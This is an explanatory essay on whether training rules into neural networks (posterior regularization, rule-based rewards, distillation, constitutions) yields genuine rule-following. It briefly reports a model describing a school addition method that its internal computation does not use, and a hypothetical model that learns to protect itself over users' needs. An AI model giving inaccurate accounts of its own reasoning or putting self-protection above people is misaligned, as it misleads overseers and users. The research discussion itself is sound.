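# Does distilling explicit rules into a neural network teach the rule or the teacher's surface behavior?

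## The question and the four ways of training a rule into a network

Sentiment classification means deciding whether a piece of text, often a sentence from a film review, is positive or negative. Neural networks do this well, but they have more trouble with sentences that change direction halfway. For example, most readers would take "The plot is thin, but the acting is superb" as praise, although its first clause is negative. In *Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules*, Hu, Ma and colleagues (2016) expressed this pattern as a rule: a sentence of the form "A but B" has the sentiment of B. They reasoned that "but" strongly signals a change of sentiment and that the clause after it generally dominates.

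Suppose a classifier labels nearly all such sentences correctly. Does it have the rule?

The network might have learned the rule, or it might have learned something simpler. Krishna, Jyothi and Iyyer (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Encoding Logic Rules in Sentiment Classification*, point out that simple methods based on which words occur, ignoring their order, already perform well on sentiment overall. A network could get the sentence about the thin plot right because "superb" is a stronger word than "thin". Or, if reviewers tend to save their praise for the second half, it could treat "but" as mildly positive. Either habit produces the right label here and the wrong one for "The acting is superb, but the film is dull".

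Overall accuracy is weak evidence of whether a network has learned the rule. Only 11.5 percent of the 1,821 test sentences in the film-review collection that both groups of researchers used have the A-but-B form. The rest satisfy the rule trivially because it doesn't apply to them. A network can also follow the rule and still be wrong, because Hu and colleagues tied the label of the whole sentence to the network's own prediction for B alone, rather than to B's true sentiment. If B is "the acting is superb" and the network misreads it as negative, then labeling the whole sentence negative follows the rule but gives the wrong answer.

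The same question comes up for any rule, meaning any explicit statement, in logic or ordinary language, of what a network's outputs should be like. "Refusals should not be judgmental" is a rule, and so is a long document on how an AI system should treat people. Developers can train a network on outputs that satisfy the rule, but this doesn't guarantee that the network will apply the rule to situations unlike its training. It may only reproduce the kind of output it trained on.

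### How networks learn from examples, rewards and teachers

A neural network is a long calculation with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. A classifier turns the words of a sentence into numbers and uses them to calculate a probability for each possible label, such as 80 percent positive and 20 percent negative. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, calculates a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again.

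To train a network on examples, the training program gives it a sentence, checks how much probability it assigned to the correct label, and changes the weights slightly to raise that probability. The program repeats this for thousands of sentences. Nothing in the procedure refers to a rule, so any weights that give the correct labels high probability will do, including weights that work by counting strong adjectives. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) describes the general problem: developers usually train a model to do well on its training data when they want it to do well on new data, and information about the correct way to generalize is not normally available.

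Language models are trained in several stages. The first, pretraining, uses an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, and produces a model that continues any text it is given. In a later stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers collect example responses to questions or requests and train the model to reproduce them token by token. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the stages after pretraining, describes the effect as local, meaning that the model learns to predict the next token when the preceding text is close to examples it has already seen. The worry about rules is similar, because a model can do very well on cases near its examples without that establishing how it will handle cases further away.

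Reinforcement learning replaces the example response with a score. Lambert illustrates this with a thermostat that should keep a room at 70°F. It receives a reward of 1 whenever the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first it switches the heater on and off at random. Over many attempts, the choices that led to reward become more frequent, until the heater comes on when the room is cold and goes off when it is warm. The thermostat learns this policy without being shown it, but other policies could get the same reward. In a room that always loses heat at the same rate, a heater on a fixed timer could do just as well, but it would fail if somebody left a window open. With language models, the action is usually a whole response, and the score applies to all of it. The score often comes from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which responses people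 would prefer.

In distillation, developers train one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs or output probabilities of another, the teacher. Hinton and colleagues introduced the term for compressing a large, slow model, or a collection of models, into a small one that needs less computation to run. Their student trains on the teacher's full set of probabilities as well as, or instead of, the correct labels. For a picture of a BMW, the teacher may give "garbage truck" a tiny probability, yet one many times larger than the probability it gives "carrot". Such ratios carry information about how the teacher generalizes that a label alone lacks. Lambert notes that the term now also covers training a smaller model on almost any kind of output from a stronger one. These outputs are often just written answers, without the probabilities.

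If a teacher's answers follow a rule, a student that matches them closely enough over a wide enough range of questions may learn the rule too. But the answers also contain phrases the teacher often uses, its usual format, and its typical choices in cases the rule leaves open. The student gets as much credit in training for reproducing these features as for anything else. These features, which accompany the rule in training but are not part of it, are the teacher's surface behavior.

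### Four routes from a written rule to a network

Four methods of training a rule into a network differ in what the network receives: adjusted probabilities, a teacher's answers, a score, or a text.

**Posterior regularization** trains a model toward adjusted probabilities. ("Posterior" is the statistician's word for the probabilities a model assigns after seeing the input.) *Posterior Regularization for Structured Latent Variable Models* (Ganchev, Graça and colleagues, 2010) explains it with a program that learns to label each word of a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on, from few or no labeled examples. The developer knows that every sentence should have at least one verb and at least one noun. A step called projection changes the model's current probabilities as little as possible to satisfy this constraint, and the model then trains toward the adjusted values. The constraint holds only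 on average, so a labeling without any verb may keep some probability. In the film-review case, suppose a network gives the whole sentence a 40 percent chance of being positive and the clause after "but" a 95 percent chance. Projection would raise the 40 percent, but it can do so only with the rule at hand. Ganchev and colleagues caution that weights that satisfy a constraint on the training text might not satisfy it on new text, and they suggest that one can keep projecting when the model is in use. A system that does this may follow the rule very well even if the network inside it never learned it.

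**Rule-guided distillation** trains the student on a teacher's answers. In the version by Hu and colleagues, the program makes a new teacher at each training step by adjusting the student's current predictions to fit the rule better. The student then trains on both the correct labels and the teacher's probabilities. Because the early teacher derives from a student that has learned almost nothing, imitation gets little weight at first and more as training goes on. The aim is a student that can work alone afterwards, which is useful where checking the rule would be slow or impossible. Hu and colleagues compare this to a human teacher who knows general rules and instructs students by giving solutions to particular questions. The comparison also suggests a risk, since some pupils can get through a page of worked arithmetic problems but are lost when the wording changes.

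**Rule-based rewards** train a model with a score. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) developed the method at OpenAI to control how a chatbot answers or declines unsafe requests, and described it in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. They broke the desired behavior into small statements that are either true or false of a response, such as that it contains a short apology, or that it criticizes the user's moral values. A second language model, the grader, estimates how likely each statement is to be true. Further rules determine which combinations are ideal, less good or unacceptable for the type of request. A weighted sum combines the results into a number, which is added to an ordinary reward for helpfulness. The model in training receives only that number, without the rules or an example answer. Earlier methods had used written principles to label data and then trained a reward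 model on the labels. Mu and colleagues put their rules directly into the reward because they thought some of the detail could be lost in those steps. Lambert describes a similar method, the rubric, in which the criteria are specific to a single prompt. If a user asks for five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit, one criterion is that the response contains exactly five.

**Training on a constitution** uses a document in ordinary language that sets out how a model should behave and often why. Some developers call this document a model specification. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a new constitution in January 2026 and said that Claude itself uses it to produce training material, including data that helps Claude learn the document, responses that follow it, and rankings of possible responses. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) trains a model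 first on generated documents that discuss its specification, and then on sample conversations. Training on generated documents like these, which can be articles, memos or stories, is called synthetic document fine-tuning. Another technique, context distillation, trains a model to answer without a text in its prompt as it would with the text there. These methods all aim to make the model act on the document when it is no longer in the prompt.

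These methods can overlap in practice. Responses written to fit a constitution are also a teacher's answers, and rankings based on the constitution can be used to set a reward. So when a model trained on a constitution behaves well, it can be hard to tell how much the text itself contributed.

### Why the difference matters

The answer matters little for film reviews. A developer who doubts that a network has learned the A-but-B rule can write a few lines of code to find the word "but" and correct the output. A rule like "be honest" has no such simple fix, because even recognizing a violation takes judgment, and honesty might be at stake in an unlimited number of situations.

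OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) compares the company's specification to a written constitution, which cannot anticipate every case that will call for its guidance. It also acknowledges two limits of training. First, no training process covers all the rare situations that appear only when a model is used at scale. Second, a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave in unintended ways in new situations. Adding examples improves coverage, but it helps much less with the second problem if the new examples share whatever accidental feature the model relied on.

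Anthropic says it wants its models to exercise judgment in novel situations by applying broad principles, with fixed prohibitions for a small number of high-stakes behaviors. A constitution adds something to demonstrations only if the model can act well in situations unlike those in its training data. Li and colleagues hypothesize that demonstrations alone often cannot prepare a model for such situations, because the same set of good answers is compatible with many different principles, or with none.

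A network can also miss the rule by learning a different, broader one, rather than by copying too narrowly. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, give the example of a model trained to follow the instruction "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics", even in unusual cases where this does not serve the person. They fear that the model would draw a broader lesson about itself, that it cares more about covering itself than about meeting the person's needs. It would then carry a rule that nobody wrote into new situations. This is a conjecture, not an experimental result, but the possibility is serious.

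## What would show that a network has learned a rule

The claim that a network has learned a rule can mean four things. It can mean that the network's output agrees with the rule on cases like those in its training, or that it agrees on new kinds of cases. It can mean that the network bases its output on the feature the rule names, such as the clause after "but", rather than on something that tends to occur with that feature. For a language model, it can also mean being able to state the rule when asked.

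The film-review rule shows how easily two methods can agree. A crude alternative would add a point for each positive word, subtract one for each negative word, and label the sentence by the sign of the total.

| Sentence | Follow the clause after "but" | Count the words |
|---|---|---|
| It starts slowly but the ending is funny and moving | positive | positive (2 − 1) |
| The cast is charming but the script is clumsy and boring | negative | negative (1 − 2) |
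| The plot is dull and the jokes are stale but I loved it | positive | negative (1 − 2) |

If the training set contained only sentences like the first two, a network could label them all correctly with either method. The two methods give different labels for the third sentence. But a network that labels it correctly might just be using the last opinion word ("loved"), which gives the right label in all three rows. Detecting that requires another sentence, such as "The plot is dull but nobody could call the acting bad".

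The rule refers to the network's own prediction for clause B, which Krishna and colleagues write as p(y | B), the probability of label y when the input is B alone. So a tester should also run the network on clause B, "I loved it", by itself.

Counting opinion words would give no answer for some sentences. *Feature Extraction Functions for Neural Logic Rule Learning* (2020) includes the example "you can taste it, but there 's no fizz", which has no obvious opinion word.

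### How the four come apart

Addition is a clean test of whether a network that matches a rule on familiar cases also matches it on new ones, because extra digits make a sum longer without changing the rule. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) report models that added almost perfectly up to the longest numbers in their training, but whose accuracy collapsed on longer ones. They also examined six remedies from earlier work, many of which delayed the collapse to longer numbers, but none of which eliminated it.

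Models do better when the rule is in their input. In *Case-Based or Rule-Based* (2024), researchers gave models the rules of addition and trained them to quote the relevant part at each step. Llama-2-7B, a small open model, then got 91.1 percent of nine-digit sums right. But this tests whether a model can apply a rule it is given, which is easier than having the rule in its weights.

A network can also get new cases right by a method other than the rule. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined the internal steps Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. The study found neither a memorized table of sums nor the carrying of digits that children learn at school. Yet if a user asks how it got the answer, the model gives the school rule and describes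 carrying the 1.

The reason a network agrees with a rule matters for predicting where the agreement will stop, though it hardly matters for a two-digit sum. A method that relies on a rough estimate might fail on larger numbers, and a chatbot that is honest only on topics that resemble its training might be dishonest on others.

Checking how a network reaches its answers is harder than checking the answers themselves. To test this, Barman and colleagues gave models a written procedure for column addition and asked for every intermediate step. On 100 sums of five-digit numbers, Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, gave 90 correct totals, but only 24 of those came with a correct sequence of steps. In the other 66 cases, the model may have used another method, or it may have calculated properly but recorded the steps incorrectly. Researchers can also change a network's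 internal activity and observe the effect on its output, or use attribution tests, which estimate, for example, how much each word contributed to a sentiment classifier's label.

A network can use a rule without being able to state it. A sentiment classifier, for example, could follow the A-but-B rule perfectly and have no way to describe it. Language models can at least try to state the rules they use. In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (2024), when the rule was that the input contains the word "bat" at least three times, a fine-tuned GPT-3 stated it as "Repeats the word 'bat' and contains the word 'bat'". Later models have done better. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-4o to make choices using randomly generated weights for different attributes. The model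 could then report those weights accurately without observing its own choices.

The opposite failure, stating a rule without being able to apply it, was common in models from 2024 and early 2025. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested seven of them on 32 concepts, such as a slant rhyme or the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed 40 percent of the tasks when asked to produce an example, and the same share when asked to edit one. They also misjudged about 27 percent of ready-made examples, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Newer models may have narrowed this gap, but a model's ability to recite its constitution still doesn't show that it will act on it.

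### Why training outputs do not settle which rule a network learned

Philosophers often point out that one set of answers can fit many rules. The best-known version of this argument is in Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) covers the argument and the main replies. Applied to networks, the argument has two premises.

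The first premise is that any finite set of cases fits many rules. Kripke imagines someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 and who now answers "68 + 57" with 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant a different operation, "quus":

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both below 57, and 5 otherwise.

Every sum the person has ever done fits quus as well as plus, and under quus the answer should have been 5. Kripke calls the suggestion that the person meant quus "absolutely wild", but the past answers don't rule it out, and anyone can invent endless variations on it.

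The second premise is that training supplies finitely many cases. This is true of adjusted probabilities, a teacher's answers and rewards. A constitution states the rule outright, but training on it still supplies finitely many cases. Training on documents about honesty rewards a model for predicting each next token in a finite set of documents, and a model could become very good at this without becoming honest. Kripke also considers a similar appeal to a stated rule, that a competent adder has a general instruction engraved on the mind "as on a slate". His sceptic answers that the instruction is made of words, which are open to deviant readings too.

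It follows that training outputs alone do not settle which rule the network learned.

Kripke's sceptic argues for a much stronger conclusion, that no fact about a person makes it true that they meant plus. A common response is that what people mean depends on how they are disposed to answer, including in cases that have never come up. This response has two problems. Some numbers are too large for any brain to handle, and people make systematic mistakes. If someone always forgets to carry and gets 28 for 19 + 19, we want to call that an error in addition, not a correct answer in some other operation.

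Developers can avoid most of this problem. They have a written rule, so they can call 28 wrong whatever rule the network has learned, and they can run the network on 68 + 57 and check the answer. But they can't test every case, and as Barman and colleagues point out, success on a finite set of new cases doesn't establish that the network will follow the rule on further ones.

Less exotic versions of the quus problem do occur. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) concerns networks that classify strings of parentheses. Either of two rules fits the 200,000 training strings. One requires the parentheses to nest properly, as in "(())", and the other requires only equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, as in "())(". The test strings have equal numbers but don't nest properly, so a network that learned the nesting rule scores 100 percent and one that learned the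 counting rule scores 0.

Networks trained on the same data can learn different rules. In *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), researchers repeated a training run with different random seeds, the numbers that determine its random choices. Accuracy on sentences like those in the training data was stable and similar across runs. On a new kind of sentence, some runs settled on a general rule, based on either grammatical structure or word order, while others alternated between competing rules during training.

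### Built-in preferences

The natural reply is that learners don't choose at random among the rules that fit. The philosopher David Lewis argued that adding large numbers is going on in the same way as before, whereas "quadding" them is doing something different, so addition is the more eligible meaning. Paul Boghossian objected that he saw no obvious notion of naturalness that would cover both mathematical functions and the properties of objects. For networks, however, the question is partly empirical, because researchers can measure a learner's built-in preferences, which they call its inductive biases.

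Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, borrowed a method from psychology for testing whether a learner has learned a rule. A rule-based learner classifies objects by the fewest features that separate the categories, while an exemplar-based learner classifies them by overall similarity to the examples it has seen. Suppose that green objects are "daxes" and purple ones are "feps", whatever their shape. Training includes a green diamond, a purple diamond and a purple circle, and the test is a green circle. A rule-based learner goes by color and answers "dax". An exemplar-based learner is equally likely to give either answer, because the green circle shares its color with a dax and its shape with a fep.

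Without the purple circle in training, both kinds of learner would answer "dax". The measure of exemplar bias is therefore the accuracy without such examples in training minus the accuracy with them.

Dasgupta and colleagues applied this to film reviews, with sentiment in place of color and the word "film" in place of shape. A small network trained on reviews without the word "film" was 84 percent accurate on reviews containing it. They then added training reviews with the word, all of the opposite sentiment to the test reviews. Accuracy fell to 30.1 percent, far worse than guessing, for an exemplar bias of 0.54, even though the added reviews were consistent with classifying by sentiment. All the networks in the comparison had reached at least 80 percent on reviews of the kind they trained on, so an ordinary test would have missed the problem.

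This result is rather discouraging for anyone hoping that built-in preferences will favor the intended rule. But it came from an older type of network, and the preference isn't universal. In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test on transformers, the design behind current language models. Small transformers generalized entirely by rule from information stored in their weights during training, but by similarity from examples in the prompt. A language model with 70 billion weights was partly rule-based even with examples in the prompt, while one with 1 billion was hardly rule-based at all. Chan and colleagues did not test how these pretrained models generalize from their weights, which matters most for training in a rule.

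"Rule-based" here means only that a network uses few features, which may be the wrong ones. A network that calls every review with the word "film" negative is rule-based in this sense. Being rule-based is also not always better, as Dasgupta and colleagues note, because a learner that applies one rule everywhere will get the exceptions wrong.

### Reversing the pairings seen in training

Varied data can also narrow the choice. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks from scratch to complete patterns of arbitrary tokens. Each prompt has three tokens in the pattern ABA or ABB, followed by two new tokens, and the network must supply the next one. If the tokens were ordinary words, "cat dog cat lamp tree" should continue with "lamp", and "cat dog dog lamp tree" with "tree".

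In one experiment, Li and Webb restricted some tokens to the A role during training and others to the B role. These restricted tokens made up 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the vocabulary, a share they call the bias. At 100 percent, a network can ignore the pattern and look only at the third token. If that token always played A in training, the network can repeat the first of the two new tokens, and otherwise the second. For the test, Li and Webb swapped these tokens' roles but kept the rule the same, so this shortcut always gives the wrong answer.

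On prompts like those in training, accuracy was near its maximum at every level of bias. On the reversed prompts, networks with a vocabulary of 100 tokens became less accurate as bias rose, and those trained with 100 percent bias failed to generalize. With larger vocabularies, networks did well on the reversed prompts at every level of bias, even at 100 percent, where the shortcut would have worked on every training prompt. Presumably a network can easily learn the role of each of 100 tokens, but with thousands it is easier to compare the tokens in the prompt with one another.

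Li and Webb also tested what the network based its answers on. They took the network's average internal activity at the third token for each pattern, and swapped one average for the other without changing the prompt. After the swap, the network gave the answer that the other pattern requires 98 percent of the time at zero bias, but almost never at full bias.

In a separate experiment on vocabulary size, the flip rate was 0 percent with 50 tokens, 5 percent with 100, and close to 100 percent with 500 to 10,000. Training on ten patterns instead of two raised the flip rate with 100 tokens from 5 to 95 percent. Architecture mattered much less, and even in simple networks without the transformer's attention mechanism, the results depended on bias and vocabulary in the same way.

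Li and Webb measured these flip rates when each network first reached 95 percent accuracy. When they kept training the small-vocabulary networks long after that, the flip rate eventually rose sharply. A network can apparently change what it bases its answers on while its accuracy stays the same.

The experiment trained small networks on meaningless tokens, without a written rule or a teacher. Li and Webb say it is unclear how this would work in large models trained on mixed data in several stages. But the experiment shows that a network can learn a rule from examples alone, even when a shortcut fits every example, and that ordinary accuracy can't reveal whether it has done so.

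### What different out-of-distribution tests can show

An out-of-distribution test uses inputs that differ in kind from the training inputs. Like training, it covers finitely many inputs, so passing it never rules out every rival rule. School exams have the same limitation but work reasonably well, which Mancoridis and colleagues attribute to people misunderstanding concepts in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and a good exam question will expose the mistake. Nobody has a comparable list of the ways networks go wrong, but testers can say what they changed and which rival rules that excludes.

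Suppose developers train a chatbot on short factual questions to follow the rule "If you don't know the answer, say so". The mildest test changes only the format, for instance by turning the questions into blank cells in a spreadsheet. Passing shows that the model doesn't admit ignorance only when the input looks like a chat message, but it may still have learned only which topics go with "I don't know". Barman and colleagues warn that many tests of this sort may resemble the training so closely that they measure only robustness to a small change.

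Testing the model on a new **subject**, such as drug doses instead of geography, addresses that rival explanation. But it is hard to know whether the subject is really new, because a language model has read about almost everything in pretraining. The two subjects may also share a cue, such as rare names in their unanswerable questions, and the model could be reacting to that cue instead of applying the rule.

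Raising the **stakes** means asking for the same dose on behalf of a nurse who is about to give the injection. A model that passes follows the rule even when much depends on it, at least in described situations. But the nurse is fictional, and the model may behave differently with a real one. With numerical rules, testers can raise the amounts involved, as the risk-aversion tests do, but a failure may then be an arithmetic error. Barman and colleagues had Qwen3-32B turn word problems into formulas and apply the formulas to new numbers. Of the 191 problems for which it found the right formula, it solved 181 with ordinary numbers and 90 with much more extreme ones.

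Tests close to the rule's **boundary** use pairs of cases that are nearly identical but call for different answers. "I loved it but the plot is dull and the jokes are stale" has the same words as the last sentence in the table and the opposite label, so no method that ignores word order can get both right. I think such pairs give the best evidence that outputs alone can provide about what a decision is based on. They work less well for vague rules. For example, people may disagree about whether the chatbot knows an answer it is 70 percent sure of. In such cases, a failure may only mean that the model's cutoff differs from the tester's.

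Finally, testers can apply **pressure** to break the rule, such as a user who insists on a number and threatens to complain without one. A pass shows that the rule outweighs that kind and amount of pressure, but the model might still break it under larger or different incentives. A model that fails may still have learned the rule but also learned to put something else first, just as a person who lies under threat may know what honesty requires.

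## A rule as a constraint on predictions: posterior regularization

Suppose a sentiment classifier gives "The acting is superb, but the film is dull" a 60 percent chance of being positive, but gives "the film is dull" on its own only a 10 percent chance. These predictions violate the A-but-B rule. Posterior regularization replaces them with the nearest probabilities that satisfy the rule well enough, a step called projection. This requires a measure of nearness and a definition of "well enough".

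### The nearest distribution that fits the rule

The measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If p(y) is the model's probability for answer y and q(y) is the adjusted probability, then

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) log( q(y) / p(y) ),

where the sum runs over all possible answers. It is zero when q and p are identical, and it grows as q puts more weight on answers that p makes unlikely. If p gives an answer no probability at all, any q that uses that answer is infinitely far away. Projection can therefore only reweight answers that the model already considers possible.

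Ganchev and colleagues define "well enough" by bounding the expected rule violation, which is its average under q. One of their rules is that a sentence should contain at least one verb. Suppose the model considers only two labelings, one with two verbs, at probability 0.3, and one with none, at 0.7. The expected number of verbs is 0.6. The nearest distribution with an expected number of 1 gives each labeling 0.5, at a divergence of 0.09, so half the probability is still on a labeling that breaks the rule. Putting all the probability on the two-verb labeling would remove the violation, but at a divergence of 1.20.

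Working with averages is practical because the tagging model in this example relates each label only to its neighbors. To rule out verbless labelings completely, the model would have to keep track, at every word, of whether a verb had appeared anywhere else in the sentence.

Several rules may be impossible to satisfy together, and many rules have exceptions, so developers often allow some slack, which is the amount by which the expected violation may exceed the bound. They can cap the total slack or add a penalty for each unit of it. Ganchev and colleagues note that the two options are equivalent, in that for every cap, some penalty size leads to the same trained model.

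Hu and colleagues charge a price, C. They also give each rule a confidence weight, λ, and score each answer by r(x,y), a number from 0 to 1 for how far answer y to input x satisfies the rule. With one rule, projection then means choosing the q that minimizes

KL(q‖p) + Cλ Σ q(y) (1 − r(x,y)).

The first term is the cost of moving away from the model, and the second is the cost of breaking the rule. Both are averages over q, so they combine into one:

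Σ q(y) log( q(y) / [ p(y) exp(−Cλ(1 − r(x,y))) ] ).

This looks like another KL divergence, except that the values in square brackets don't add up to 1. Dividing them by their total, Z, fixes that and changes the expression only by a constant. Since a KL divergence is smallest when its two distributions are the same, the solution is

q(y|x) = p(y|x) exp(−Cλ(1 − r(x,y))) / Z.

The program multiplies each of the model's probabilities by a penalty factor and rescales the results to sum to 1. The factor is 1 for an answer that satisfies the rule perfectly and, if λ is infinite, 0 for an answer that breaks it. Hu and colleagues use such hard rules in a program that tags names in text, where a tag for the continuation of an organization's name cannot follow a tag for the start of a person's name.

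### The film-review rule in numbers

The A-but-B rule is softer. If b is the network's probability that clause B is positive, Hu and colleagues set r to (1 + b)/2 for the answer "positive" and (2 − b)/2 for "negative". They use C = 6 and λ = 1. For the sentence about the dull film, b is 0.10:

| Answer | p | r | Penalty factor exp(−6(1 − r)) | p × factor | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.067 | 0.040 | 0.12 |
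| negative | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.741 | 0.296 | 0.88 |

The projection turns a weak "positive" into a fairly confident "negative", but it can't reverse every prediction. Here it divides the odds of "positive" by about 11, and it would change them by a factor of only 20 even if the network were certain about clause B. If the network had given the whole sentence a 99 percent chance of being positive, the same division by 11 would leave q at 90 percent positive, against the rule.

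This weakness comes partly from how the rule is translated into numbers. An answer that completely contradicts clause B still has an r of 0.5. In a footnote, Hu and colleagues mention another way to translate the same English sentence, which they call probably more intuitive. It sets r to b for "positive" and 1 − b for "negative". With that version, q(positive) would be 0.01 instead of 0.12, and even the 99 percent prediction would fall to 45 percent.

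### The same target as a reward

Reinforcement learning looks like a very different procedure, because the model tries out answers and receives scores for them. But developers who train language models this way usually add a penalty for moving far from the original model, and that penalty is also a KL divergence. The training program tries to maximize

average reward − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where π is the model in training, π_ref is the original model and β is the price of moving away from it. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain what the penalty is for. Without it, the best possible model would produce only the highest-scoring text, over and over, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. With it, the optimum is

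π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(reward(y)/β) / Z.

This has the same form as the projection formula, and the proof is much the same. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short version, which combines the reward and the penalty into a single KL divergence from the target. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2018) had already matched the two frameworks term by term in *Deep Generative Models with Learnable Knowledge Constraints*. The constraint corresponds to the reward, and the model before projection corresponds to the reference policy.

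Suppose a model starts at 60 percent positive on the film review and receives a reward of 0.55 for answering "positive" and 0.95 for "negative". With β = 1/6, the optimum is again 12 percent positive. A rule can therefore define the same target whether it is used as a constraint or as a reward.

The methods differ in how they move the network toward the target. In posterior regularization, the program computes q and trains the network to give high probability to the answers that are likely under q, which minimizes KL(q‖p). In reinforcement learning, the network produces answers, and training minimizes the divergence in the other direction, from the network to the target. Both methods would lead to the same distribution if the network could match the target exactly, but otherwise they compromise differently. KL(q‖p) is large when the network gives too little probability to an answer that is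 likely under the target, while the reverse divergence is large when the network often produces answers that have almost no probability under the target.

The starting point can also differ, because the penalty that Korbak and colleagues analyze uses a fixed original model, whereas Hu and colleagues recompute q from the network's current predictions at every step. If a network copied q exactly and still gave clause B 10 percent, the next projection would lower the probability that the whole sentence is positive from 12 percent to about 1 percent. Training on the true labels at the same time limits this drift. A bound of the kind Ganchev and colleagues use also limits it, because projection changes nothing once the model meets the bound.

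### Where the assurance lies

Korbak and colleagues distinguish a target that fails to capture what the developer wanted from training that fails to reach the target. The formulas above describe only the target.

Posterior regularization's guarantee applies to q. A program that can evaluate the rule on an input can also compute q for it, however different the input is from the training data. How closely q follows the rule depends on the weights. A hard rule excludes every violation, a bound without slack holds on average, and a soft rule may still be overridden by a confident network, as in the 99 percent example.

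Once the developer removes the projection, the trained network is not guaranteed to satisfy the constraint on new inputs. Training moves p toward q on the training inputs, and neither formula constrains p on other inputs. Even on the training inputs, p may violate the constraint, since a simple model may have no setting of its weights that satisfies it.

In one comparison, Hu and colleagues trained a network through the projection, so that training optimized the projected predictions directly. With the projection in place, the system labeled 88.3 percent of film-review test sentences correctly, compared with 87.2 percent for an ordinary network trained without the rule. The network trained through the projection scored only 85.1 percent when used without it. Training this way apparently made the network itself less accurate than the ordinary one, although the full system improved. A developer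 who looked only at the projected predictions would have missed this. These figures cover all sentences, most of which contain no "but", so they don't measure rule-following directly.

A language model has too many possible responses to list them all and compute q for each. If every response either follows a rule or breaks it, as with a ban on curse words, the developer can discard each response that breaks the rule and generate another. Korbak and colleagues treat this filtering as another way to reach the same sort of target without changing the model's weights. Filtering, too, ensures that responses follow the rule only while the filter is in use.

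Neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit logic, has the same division. In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) contrast the semantic loss, a penalty for rule violations that applies only during training, with systems that keep using a logical reasoning layer after training. Some reasoning layers ensure that the system never gives an output inconsistent with the rule. The semantic loss offers no such assurance unless training brings the penalty to exactly zero, and even then the network may break the rule on test inputs or on inputs outside the training distribution.

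### Satisfying a rule with the wrong concepts

Even when the rule stays in place, a program often has to evaluate it on the network's own interpretation of the input, such as its prediction for clause B. If that interpretation is wrong, the output can satisfy the rule for the wrong reason.

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) studied systems in which a network identifies concepts in an input, such as the digits in two images, and a known rule derives the label from them, such as their sum. Developers usually train these systems only on the final labels. A reasoning shortcut is a solution that fits the training labels as well as possible but uses concepts that differ from the intended ones.

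Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, give a small example. A network has to learn to read handwritten images of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and it has only two facts to go on:

- the image of 0 and the image of 3 add up to 3;
- the image of 1 and the image of 2 add up to 3.

Even if each image must stand for a different digit, eight readings satisfy both facts. In one of them, the network reads 0 and 3 correctly but takes every 1 for a 2 and every 2 for a 1. It still gets every training sum right. But given the images of 1 and 3, it would apply the correct rule of addition to the wrong digits, adding 2 and 3 to get 5.

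Swapped concepts could be more serious in a self-driving car. Marconato and colleagues describe a car with the rule that it must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. If the network classifies pedestrians as red lights, the car still stops whenever it should, so even a training set with every possible combination of lights and pedestrians wouldn't reveal the error. But if a developer reuses the network in an ambulance and adds a rule that it may pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance could drive on with people in the road.

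This example is hypothetical, but reasoning shortcuts turn up readily in experiments. Marconato and colleagues trained three types of system to add two handwritten digits, with every pair of digits in the training data. Among runs that fitted the labels almost perfectly, between 83 and 100 percent had learned a shortcut, depending on the type of system. A network that looks at both images together can, for instance, read a 3 and a 5 as two 4s. When the researchers made the networks process each digit separately, the shortcuts disappeared. They came back when training included only 16 of the 100 possible pairs. In that experiment, the system with the semantic loss scored 99.3 out of 100 on the sums and 0.2 on the digits. (These are F1 scores, which count both false alarms and misses.)

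On real driving scenes, a system with a reasoning layer scored 71.4 on actions but only 39.4 on the concepts behind them. Adding concept labels to its training raised the concept score to 60.5 but lowered the action score to 68.2.

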